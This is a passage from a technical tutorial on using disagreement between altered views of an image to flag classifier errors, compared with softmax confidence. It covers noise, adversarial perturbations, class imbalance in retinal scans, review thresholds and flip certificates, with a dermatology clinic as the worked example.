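On clean images, the classifier's own confidence was better at detecting errors than disagreement between views. But the confidence comes from the same image and network as the prediction, so whatever makes the prediction wrong can also make the confidence wrong. This can happen under a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Suppose a fault in the clinic's camera makes its photographs grainy. A classifier trained on clean photographs may mistake the grain on a harmless mole for the irregular texture of a melanoma, and give "malignant" a probability of 0.95. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then too high to flag the error, but a view with less grain might expose it by getting a different prediction.

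### Removing the noise that caused the error

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This partly cancels random noise but hardly changes the mole's shape and colour, which extend over many pixels. The mild 3 × 3 blur that Kalita and Singh used would reduce the standard deviation of the noise by about 36% if the noise in each pixel is independent. The probability of "malignant" should therefore fall on the blurred view if noise caused that answer, and stay high if the mole did. Blurring can then change the predictions for two photographs with the same logits by different amounts, depending on whether each prediction is right, so the redundancy condition fails.

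Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used this idea to detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They "squeeze" an image by removing detail that people don't need to recognise it, then compare the classifier's predictions before and after. One squeezer reduces the number of values a pixel can take. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it.

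Handwritten digits show most clearly why squeezing can work. Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the squeezer turns everything below 0.5 black and everything else white. If an attacker changes pixels by up to 0.3, pixels that started below 0.2 stay below 0.5, and those that started above 0.8 stay above it. Most of a digit's pixels are close to black or white, so squeezing restores them. One attack made the network misread every altered digit, but the network read all of them correctly after they were squeezed.

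Squeezing must also leave predictions on ordinary images mostly unchanged. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 pixel median filter raised accuracy on attacked images from 2% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 95% to 89%. The filter therefore changes some predictions on ordinary images, and each change can cause a false alarm.

To turn the comparison into a warning, Xu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, which gives twice the total variation distance. With several squeezers, they keep the largest result:

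$$s(x)=\max_k\sum_y\left|p_0(y)-p_k(y)\right| .$$

Taking the maximum over the squeezers helps when only one of them removes the attacker's change, because an average would dilute the signal. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary images exceeded it. On new images, the test caught 98% of successful attacks on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of ordinary images respectively. Detection rates varied greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the test caught only 21% of the successful examples from one fast attack that makes larger changes, and Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers can undo only small changes.

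*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes a method for adapting networks during use that relies on the same effect. Every altered view includes a smoothing or filtering step that weakens an attacker's change, so the change remains strongest in the unaltered image. The method then discards the view whose internal features agree least with the rest and pools the predictions from the other views.

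Koziak and Guo aim to improve predictions rather than give a warning, but their reasoning affects the choice of disagreement measure. Smoothing is likely to make all the views agree on a label that differs from the original prediction, and variance and vote entropy count this as perfect agreement. To catch such errors, a tester therefore has to compare the views with the original prediction as well as with one another.

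### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Under this mechanism, consistency should help most when a view can partly undo the corruption. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 test pictures with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. They used their 14 fully trained networks and again measured how well each score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones.

Across all corruptions, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828 and MSP had 0.835, so a shift doesn't by itself make consistency the better score. On the four noise corruptions, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It lost by about 0.04 on blur, probably because none of the six views can restore detail that a blur has removed. On weather effects and digital damage such as compression, it was roughly equal or worse.

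Blurring was the most useful single view under noise. A score from the blurred view alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. This fits the explanation that smoothing exposes predictions that depend on the noise.

Noise also made the networks badly overconfident. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, averaged 0.38 on the noise corruptions, the gap for a network with 88% confidence and 50% accuracy. Kalita and Singh measured how much the AUROC rose when they combined the consistency measures with confidence in a single model, compared with using confidence alone. Across the 19 corruptions, this gain tended to be larger where the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

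These gains depended on labelled examples of the corruption being present when they fitted the combined model:

| Labelled pictures for fitting the combined model | Gain in AUROC on noisy pictures |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean pictures only | +0.009 |
| Every family of corruption except noise | +0.002 |

When fitted on the other families, the combined score did worse than confidence alone, by 0.046 for blur and 0.012 for digital damage. Fitting on clean pictures transfers poorly because flips add almost no information beyond confidence there, so the fitted model gives them little weight even when noise appears.

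The plain consistency score needs no fitting, and it beat the margin on noisy photographs. But it would give a worse ranking on clean or blurred ones, so the clinic would have to know that its photographs contain this kind of noise before switching. To find out whether the classifier has become overconfident, the clinic would need correct diagnoses for some of the new photographs.

The results were also less favourable for frozen networks. On corruptions that Kalita and Singh generated themselves, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.815 for MSP, and adding stability and confidence change to a confidence model left its AUROC unchanged.

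### Deliberately altered and unfamiliar images

An attack can distort a network's confidence far more than noise does, because it searches for a change that makes the network confident in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh applied a standard attack to their 14 CIFAR-10 networks with three budgets. A budget of 2/255 means no colour value may change by more than 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. They also tested the networks on two kinds of unfamiliar picture: house numbers from SVHN, which look nothing like the training pictures, and CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble them but belong to other classes.

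The table gives the AUROC for telling ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from altered or unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's internal features are from those of the training classes. The score in the last row measures how far these features move across the six views.

| Score | CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
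|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise view only | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Label stability | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.801 | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

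Under attack, MSP did worse than guessing because the altered pictures had higher confidence than the ordinary ones. At the largest budget, the altered picture had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs. Someone who expected only attacks could treat very high confidence as a warning, but that rule would miss ordinary errors, which tend to have low confidence.

The consistency score beat MSP in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment. On a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures at the smallest budget, it also ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.32 for MSP. Its advantage came from the views that smooth or otherwise change the picture, since adding a little more noise was nearly useless against the two stronger attacks. The movement of the internal features was an even better detector, so a score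 based only on labels and confidence misses some of the information the views provide.

An attacker who knows about the test can evade it, but usually at the cost of more visible changes or fewer successful attacks.

The unfamiliar pictures bear more directly on epistemic uncertainty. A CIFAR-10 network has no class for house numbers, so it labels them all wrongly. The consistency score trailed MSP by 0.049 on SVHN and by 0.009 on CIFAR-100, and label stability did much worse. This suggests that disagreement is not an especially good measure of missing knowledge. Many unfamiliar pictures must have kept their wrong label about as reliably as familiar pictures kept their labels.

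The noise view alone beat MSP in 39 of 42 runs on SVHN. Kalita and Singh hadn't predicted this, and it didn't hold on CIFAR-100, so the result needs repeating on other data. Disagreement detected unfamiliar images better in Kahl and colleagues' segmentation experiments, where ambiguity in the familiar images had made average entropy less reliable. Most CIFAR-10 pictures are unambiguous, which makes unfamiliar images easier to detect with MSP.

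### Predictions that are stable and wrong

Kalita and Singh tested seven frozen networks, including the retinal network that missed most of the drusen scans. All seven classified between 57% and 66% of the test scans correctly, yet kept their label on 91% to 94% of the views. The four convolutional networks averaged about 63% accuracy.

This is partly because the classes were not equally common in training. Nearly half of the training scans were normal and few showed drusen, while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. A classifier trained on uneven data learns to favour common classes when a scan is unclear, which is sensible if new patients come in the same proportions but causes errors if they don't.

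If the scans of each disease look the same as before and only the proportions have changed, we can correct the class probabilities. We multiply each one by the class's new frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This is equivalent to adding the logarithm of that ratio to each logit. The next table shows the correction for one scan, using invented probabilities and the real class frequencies.

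| Class | Share in training | Share in test | Factor | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.472 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| New blood vessels under the retina | 0.344 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Swelling from diabetes | 0.105 | 0.25 | 2.38 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Drusen | 0.080 | 0.25 | 3.13 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The label changes from normal to drusen, although the scan and the network's features haven't changed. Disagreement between views can't reveal this error, because the preference for "normal" multiplies the odds of normal against drusen by the same factor in every view, 5.9 relative to a balanced mixture. If the uncorrected probability of "normal" varies between 0.60 and 0.75 across views, the label never flips.

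Kalita and Singh summarise the problem as a gap, the accuracy minus the average consistency score. A network with an accuracy of 0.63 and an average consistency of 0.93 has a gap of −0.30. Across 33 runs with several ways of training the convolutional networks, correcting for the true disease frequencies in the test data shrank the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162 and raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. A clinic rarely knows these frequencies for its new patients. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from the predictions, without labels, the average gap shrank only to −0.224.

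They also tested whether the networks failed because their features came from everyday photographs. Retraining a whole network on the scans roughly halved its gap, but a network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206. Compared with a frozen network at about the same accuracy, it had a slightly larger gap (−0.331 against −0.308). Unsuitable features therefore probably don't explain the whole gap. Some of it remains unexplained, because frozen networks had gaps of about −0.10 to −0.13 even on scans with the training frequencies.

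Kalita and Singh created the same problem in CIFAR-10 to check that class frequencies can cause stable errors. They removed most of the training pictures of birds and cats, trained the final layer of a frozen network on the remaining pictures, and tested it on equal numbers of pictures from every class.

| Bird and cat pictures kept for training | Accuracy, all classes | Birds and cats recognised | Label stability on birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
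|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.863 | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.821 | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 0.749 | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

The share of birds and cats that the network recognised fell from 77% to 9%, while label stability on them fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. More pictures of birds and cats would have prevented these errors, so this looks like a clear case of epistemic uncertainty that the test barely detects.

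The last column complicates that reading, because with 2% of the pictures, the correction removed about 80% of the increase in the gap without any new pictures of birds or cats. The frozen features came from ImageNet, which contains many birds and cats, so the network could already represent them. Its error was mostly in the frequencies it had learned for them. Correcting the frequencies would probably help less with a disease that neither the pretraining nor the clinic's own photographs covered.

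### Whether average consistency predicts a network's accuracy

The average consistency over many images may be useful even when the score for one image is not. Suppose another hospital sends the clinic 5,000 photographs without diagnoses, and the clinic wants to know how accurate its classifier will be on them. It could run the classifier on the views of every photograph and use the average consistency as a guide.

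Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, give the best evidence for this approach. Their score, effective invariance, compares the original prediction $p_0$ with the prediction $p_1$ on one view:

$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p_0(\hat y)\,p_1(\hat y)} & \text{if both have the label }\hat y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If "benign" has a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.8 on the view, the score is 0.85. If it has a probability of 0.55 on both, the score is 0.55, so a stable prediction still scores low when its probability is low. If the predicted label changes between the original and the view, the score is 0.

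They calculated the average score for each of 150 ImageNet networks, using quarter turns and a greyscale version of each picture as the views. The eight test sets included ordinary photographs, sketches, artworks and heavily blurred pictures. Networks with a higher average score tended to be more accurate, with a linear correlation above 0.84 in every case they report. The relationship also held for a single network across different corruptions of ImageNet, with correlations above 0.9.

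On the shifted test sets, effective invariance, which combines label agreement with confidence, tracked accuracy better than either average confidence or label agreement alone. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures only how far the probabilities move. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, less movement went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86, but on three shifted sets the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. A network's probabilities on hard pictures are often spread over many classes, and they may move very little even when the label is wrong.

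Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, extend the idea to text. They make ten altered copies of each input and record the share of copies that receive the most common label. They tested 3,222 networks on small photographs, product reviews and pairs of sentences, using back-translation as one way to alter text. They report a strong correlation between this share and accuracy on data from other sources. To get a wide enough range of quality, they trained many of the text networks with some random labels. Ranking networks is easier when some are much worse than others, so the correlation may be weaker among the few good candidates a clinic would consider.

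Kalita and Singh tested whether consistency provides any information that ordinary accuracy doesn't. For 13 networks, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures predicted the ranking on corrupted ones almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. After they accounted for clean accuracy, the rank correlation between average consistency and accuracy on the corrupted pictures was only 0.08. Consistency seemed to identify networks that were more accurate on corrupted pictures than their clean accuracy implied, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but this depended on one badly trained network. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.19. These results are a small basis for a general rule because they come from only 13 networks and from corruptions the researchers made themselves.

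These results are compatible with those from 2022 because Deng and colleagues measured consistency on the shifted pictures, while Kalita and Singh measured it on clean pictures and tried to predict performance on other data. The 2022 correlations across networks may still be due in large part to good networks tending to do well on every test set. Deng and colleagues compare effective invariance with several other scores, but not with clean accuracy.

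However, the clinic can't use clean accuracy to answer its question about the 5,000 photographs, because a network's clean accuracy is the same whether the photographs come from a hospital with a good camera or a bad one. Results for one network across many corruptions are more relevant here than results for many networks.

Confidence is again a strong alternative. Average thresholded confidence sets an MSP threshold on labelled clean pictures so that the share of pictures above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is 86% accurate and 86% of the clean pictures have an MSP above 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 65% of the new pictures exceed it, the estimated accuracy on them is 65%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Kalita and Singh found an average error of 4.9 percentage points for this method, and 12.4 points when they replaced MSP with the consistency score. Effective invariance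 might do better than their consistency score because it gives lower scores to stable but unsure predictions, but neither study compares it with average thresholded confidence.

All these estimates still have trouble with networks that are stable but wrong. On the retinal scans, average consistency was about 0.3 higher than accuracy. More generally, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the evaluated network become less reliable under distribution shift, because the network's predictions are biased. The paper's method adds a second, broadly trained model for guidance.

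*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) instead combines confidence with dispersity, or how widely a network's predictions spread over the classes. A retinal network that almost never predicts drusen would have low dispersity even if its labels were stable. The clinic would still need a rough idea of how many of its patients have drusen, because a classifier that seldom predicts a rare disease may be right.

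## Setting a threshold, acting on a flag and reporting the result

A disagreement score helps a clinic only if somebody acts on it, so the clinic needs a threshold above which it flags a photograph and a plan for handling flagged ones. No single threshold works everywhere, because the scores depend on the classifier, the photographs and the chosen views.

### Choosing the threshold

The clinic sets the threshold on labelled photographs of its own patients that were not used to train the classifier or choose the strength of the views. It can start from the number of cases its dermatologists have time to review. If they can review 15% of the photographs, the clinic ranks the labelled ones by disagreement and puts the threshold where 15% lie above it. Alternatively, it can start from the error rate it will allow among accepted photographs, lower the threshold until the labelled photographs below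 it meet that rate, and then check whether the dermatologists can handle that many flags.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled photographs and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong. A rule flags 60 of the errors and 90 of the correct predictions.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Accepted | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule sends 150 photographs to review, and the classifier mislabeled 60 of them (40%). It also mislabeled 40 of the 850 accepted photographs, an error rate of 4.7%, down from 10% without review. Reviewing 150 photographs picked at random would have caught about 15 errors and left the rate at about 10%.

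The 4.7% error rate is an estimate, based on the 40 errors this rule left among 850 accepted photographs. If the clinic's limit is 5%, it would need to find no more than about 31 errors among those 850 to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. The overall rate can also hide a high error rate for one class. If the set contains 50 melanomas and 20 of the 40 errors are melanomas labelled benign, the clinic would accept a wrong answer for 40% of its melanomas.

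Label stability takes only a few values, so a threshold on it may not flag exactly as many photographs as the clinic can review. Suppose the clinic can review 150 and uses six views of each photograph. If 80 photographs have at least two flips and 210 have at least one, no threshold flags exactly 150. The clinic can use MSP to choose among the photographs with one flip, or use a finer measure than label stability, such as total variation distance.

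Picking the best threshold on the test images and reporting the result on the same images exaggerates the benefit. In *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation*, Ozturk, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) used a second view only when the classifier's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and they tried 11 thresholds on the test images. For one network, the best threshold raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.2%, but some of that gain may come from choosing the best of 11 results.

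*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) follows a safer procedure, though it measures uncertainty with ensembles rather than altered views. The researchers fixed each policy in advance and applied it once to previously unused test images. They report how often each policy refers an image to a radiologist and how often it recommends no biopsy for a malignant nodule. They don't count the images sent to a radiologist as correctly classified.

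A fixed threshold can also become outdated. If the camera develops a fault, more photographs may exceed the threshold than the dermatologists can review. Flagging a fixed 15% of each day's photographs keeps the workload steady, but lets more errors through on days when the classifier makes more of them. The clinic therefore needs an alarm for changes in its photographs, and MSP seems better suited to this than flips. Kalita and Singh set alarm thresholds on some kinds of corruption and tested them on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to shifted and ordinary data, was 0.94 with MSP and 0.76 with label stability.

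### Giving MSP the same budget

The clinic should flag the 150 photographs with the lowest MSP and count the errors among them before attributing the 60 caught errors to the views. If it finds 65, the error rate among accepted photographs falls to 4.1% without any extra views. If it finds 45, the rate is 6.5%, and using the views caught 15 more errors with the same amount of review.

Both rules will flag many of the same photographs, so the comparison depends on those that only one rule flags. Suppose both rules flag the same 100 photographs, which include 50 errors. The rule based on the views also flags 50 others with 10 errors, and MSP flags a different 50 with 15. A difference of 10 against 15 could easily be due to chance, so the clinic would need more labelled photographs to choose between the rules. A score that combines the two should be compared with them at the same review budget.

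### Sending flagged cases to a person

Flagged cases usually go to a specialist. In the example, the classifier was right on 90 of the 150 flagged photographs, or 60%. Review therefore reduces errors only if the dermatologists are right on more than 60% of these photographs, and the photographs may be hard for people too.

If the dermatologists are right on 90% of the photographs they review, 15 errors remain among those and 40 among the accepted ones, for an overall error rate of 5.5%. Assuming perfect review would give 4%. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) acknowledges that its calculations assume reviewers can correct whatever they receive, and that it didn't measure this with human readers.

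*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* compares altered views with dropout as ways to choose what to defer for review. The task is to segment blood vessels in photographs of the retina, so the study defers individual pixels rather than whole images. The altered-view method uses the six versions of each image described earlier, and the dropout method runs the network 30 times. The study combines each method with three deferral rules.

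The first rule applies one threshold to every image. The second sets a separate threshold for each image so that it always defers the most uncertain quarter of that image's pixels. The third multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by $1-c$, where $c=2|p-0.5|$ measures how far the probability of "vessel" is from 0.5. If two pixels have an uncertainty of 0.05, the one with a probability of 0.52 scores 0.048 and the one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008.

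| Rule | Dropout: pixels deferred | Dropout: fall in error rate | Views: pixels deferred | Views: fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 33.4% | 26.5% | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Separate threshold for each image | 25.0% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Uncertainty weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 10.9% | 48.8% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

With views and a separate threshold for each image, the error rate fell from 6.4% on all pixels to 1.3% on the accepted pixels. The views took 0.86 seconds per image, compared with 2.65 for dropout.

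These results are less certain than they appear in the table. The test set has only 20 images. The AUROC for finding wrong pixels with 30 dropout runs differs between two of the paper's tables, at 0.722 in one and 0.838 in the other. The views have 0.881 in both, so their advantage could be 0.16 or 0.04. The largest fall in error rate is 79.5% with a quarter of the pixels deferred, but a separate comparison gives at most 75.4%, even with 30% deferred.

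The comparison also lacks a proper single-run baseline. The paper gives the ordinary network an AUROC of 0.5, as if one run contained no information about uncertainty. But the probability at each pixel is a confidence score, so the results can't show that the six views were worth running.

*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* compares views and dropout using the same number of runs for each. The views still ranked errors better in all 24 comparisons across four datasets, but by only 0.035 on average (interval 0.004 to 0.065). The ranking of methods changed most when the unit of review or the definition of an error changed, which is another reason not to apply the pixel results to whole-image classifiers.

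### Averaging the views

Averaging predictions resolves a flag without human review, but the new label may be wrong. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* tests averaging over eight orientations only when the entropy of the first prediction exceeds a threshold. The threshold selected 46% of the tissue images, and averaging only for those kept the full accuracy gain of 0.50 percentage points with about 4.2 runs per image instead of eight. Among the images whose label flipped, however, neither the entropy nor the margin of the first prediction could distinguish useful corrections from new errors (AUROC about 0.56). A clinic can therefore use the entropy to decide when to average, but not whether to trust a changed label.

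Simple averaging also gives a misleading view as much influence as a helpful one. Shanmugam and colleagues found that crops often cut off the white stamen that identifies a bougainvillea, but kept the petal texture that the network needed for roses. They therefore learned the weights from labelled pictures. One version of their method has a weight for each view, and the other has one for each combination of view and class. The second can give crops less influence on "bougainvillea" than on "rose", but with 30 views and 102 kinds of flower it must learn 3,060 weights.

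On the flower photographs, learned weights raised the accuracy of a small network from 90.3% to 92.6%, while simple averaging raised it to only 90.5%. On ImageNet, the two methods differed little. One large network scored 75.8% without averaging, 76.9% with a simple average and 76.8% with learned weights. Learning the weights can also show which views to drop. When the same network started with 128 views, only 37 received a weight above zero.

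A clinic can instead keep the original label and let the views change only the confidence. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, mix the original probabilities $p_0$ with a weighted combination of the views, $p_{\text{views}}$:

$$p=(1-\omega)\,p_0+\omega\,p_{\text{views}} .$$

Conde and colleagues fit the weights and an upper limit for $\omega$ on 1,000 labelled pictures. For each new picture, $\omega$ starts at the limit and falls in steps of 0.01 until the original label has the highest probability. Suppose "benign" has a probability of 0.60 on the original photograph and 0.30 in the combined views, and the limit is 0.5. The first mixture gives "benign" 0.45, which would change the label. At $\omega=0.33$ it has 0.501, so the label stays "benign" with a confidence of about 50%. The views' disagreement with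 the original therefore lowers the confidence without changing the label. Conde and colleagues report better calibration than earlier methods in most of their comparisons.

A hospital that has bought a classifier may have no access to its weights or training data. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) addresses this case for CT scans, using only the classifier's output probabilities. It alters each scan with changes such as rotation, noise, motion blur and undersampling, each at three strengths. A radiologist checked that every strength was clinically plausible. Medium undersampling, for example, resembles a scan at half the radiation dose.

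Forcing the views to agree can make confidence less trustworthy. Some vision-language models classify a picture by comparing it with a written prompt for each class. One method adjusts the prompts for every new picture to make the average prediction over its views more certain. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on ten datasets in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*. Average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.6%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.7 to 11.7 percentage points. Their alternative moves the original prediction towards the views' average and keeps it uncertain when that average is uncertain. With this alternative, average accuracy was 65.7% and the average gap was 3.7 points.

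### Giving several answers or none

A classifier can also return a set of labels. Conformal prediction chooses the size of the set so that it contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In a simple version, the clinic records the probability the classifier gives the correct label on each labelled calibration photograph. If that probability is at least 0.08 on 95% of the photographs, the set for a new photograph includes every label with a probability of 0.08 or more. The exact calculation includes a small correction for the number of calibration photographs. The 95% is an average over new photographs of the same kind, so the rate may be lower for a rare disease.

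Smaller sets are more useful to the nurse, because a set that contains both "benign" and "malignant" amounts to an abstention. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports that learned weighting of the views makes the sets smaller. Averaging can do this by raising the probability of the correct class on the calibration photographs, which raises the cut-off and leaves fewer wrong classes above it. To keep the guarantee, the clinic has to learn the weights on different photographs from those it uses to set the cut-off.

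Abstaining makes sense if better information is easy to get. If the flips come from blur or poor light, the nurse can take another photograph before anyone calls a dermatologist. Ozturk and colleagues tested real extra pictures, such as faces and objects from other angles and brain scans in other planes. They chose the most useful extra view for each class and, when the first prediction was uncertain, averaged it with the prediction from that view. This raised one network's accuracy on brain scans from 82.6% to 86.7%. On faces, adding a randomly chosen angle to every picture lowered the same network's accuracy from 78.8% to 58.1%, so the nurse needs to know which extra picture to take.

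### Using flags to improve the training data

If compression causes most of the flips, the clinic can train the classifier on compressed copies of its existing photographs. If many transformations cause flips mostly in one kind of lesion, labelling more lesions of that kind is a reasonable next step.

Labelling only flagged photographs would leave out errors that are stable across the views, such as the missed drusen scans. The clinic should also have dermatologists label a random sample of accepted photographs. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would contain about five errors. These labels add missing cases to the training set and show whether the error rate among accepted photographs is still close to 4.7%.

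### A guarantee against flips

The clinic may sometimes want to know that a label is stable without running the views. Kalita and Singh derive such a guarantee from their inequality, by which a label can flip only if the margin is no larger than $\sqrt2$ times the size of the logit change. For a guarantee at the 5% level, the steps are:

1. Collect 1,000 photographs like those the clinic will receive. They need no labels.
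2. Run the classifier on each original and on all its views. For each photograph, take the largest logit change and multiply it by $\sqrt2$:

$$R(x)=\sqrt2\,\max_k\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2 .$$

3. Sort the 1,000 values from smallest to largest and take the 951st. The position is $1{,}001\times0.95=950.95$, rounded up. Call this value $\hat q$.
4. Run the classifier once on a new photograph and certify its label if the margin is greater than $\hat q$.

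If $\hat q$ is 6, a photograph with a margin of 7.2 gets a certificate, while the nurse's photograph, with a margin of 0.4, does not.

The proof uses only the order of the values. If a certified label flips on one of the views, the new photograph's $R$ must be at least as large as its margin, which is larger than $\hat q$. The new photograph comes from the same source as the other 1,000, so its $R$ is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the sorted list. Only the last 50 places are above $\hat q$, so the probability that $R$ exceeds $\hat q$ is 50 in 1,001, just under 5%.

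Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs with frozen networks. The share of pictures that were certified and then flipped never exceeded the chosen level.

| Level | Pictures certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy if not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

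At the 5% level, the certified share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, where margins were large compared with the logit changes. The rule is cautious because $\hat q$ is close to the largest value found on any calibration picture and because it counts logit changes that don't bring another class closer.

The 5% is a share of all pictures, not only of certified ones. If the rule certifies 23.2% of pictures, more than a fifth of the certified ones could flip without breaking the guarantee. If it certifies 1.2%, the guarantee adds nothing, because the share that is certified and flips can't exceed 1.2%. In practice, fewer than one certified picture in a thousand flipped on average, which is much better than the rule guarantees.

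Kalita and Singh also calculated an upper limit on the flip probability for each picture, which gives some information about pictures that aren't certified. The limits are loose, though. For the convolutional networks, they averaged 0.27, while the observed flip rate was 0.05.

The guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift, because the new photographs come from a different source than the calibration set. Grain from a faulty camera could move the logits further than they moved on any of the 1,000 photographs, and $\hat q$ would then be too small. When Kalita and Singh calibrated on clean pictures and tested on corrupted ones, no certified label flipped, but the rule certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted pictures. After a change of camera, the clinic can restore the guarantee by collecting 1,000 new photographs and repeating the first three steps.

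The certificate also covers only the transformations and strengths used in calibration, and it doesn't mean the label is correct. The program that labels everything benign has a $\hat q$ of zero, so its wrong label on every melanoma would be certified.

### What to report

Someone who reads a flip rate needs enough detail to repeat the test and judge what the result means. A report should state:

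- every transformation, with its range of strengths, and whether any view combined several of them;
- how the tester checked that the correct label stays the same, who judged the altered inputs, and how many they judged for each transformation and class;
- whether training included the same transformations, and over what range;
- the number of views per input, and whether they were random draws or a fixed list;
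- the flip rate for each transformation, before any pooled score;
- the results of MSP from a single run on the same inputs and with the same review budget;
- the threshold, the data used to choose it, the share of cases sent to review and the error rate among accepted cases;
- the flip rate, the number of flagged cases and the remaining errors for each class.

The wording should go no further than the test did. The next table gives examples for the clinic's classifier.

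| Result | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The label flips under compression but not under other changes | "Sensitive to JPEG compression at quality 75" | "Epistemically uncertain" |
| No flips in 30 random rotations | "No flips in 30 rotations of up to 5 degrees" | "Reliable" |
| 40% of flagged predictions are wrong, and 4.7% of accepted ones | "Flagged predictions were wrong more often in this test set" | "The views find errors that confidence misses" |
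| On new photographs, disagreement clearly finds more errors than MSP with the same review budget | "Disagreement improved error detection for this classifier and these photographs" | "Disagreement is a better confidence score than MSP" |
| With more training data, disagreement falls on new photographs of the same kind | "More training data reduced part of the disagreement" | "All the disagreement was epistemic" |
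| The margin is above $\hat q$ | "Certified against the tested changes at the 5% level" | "Correct with 95% probability" |
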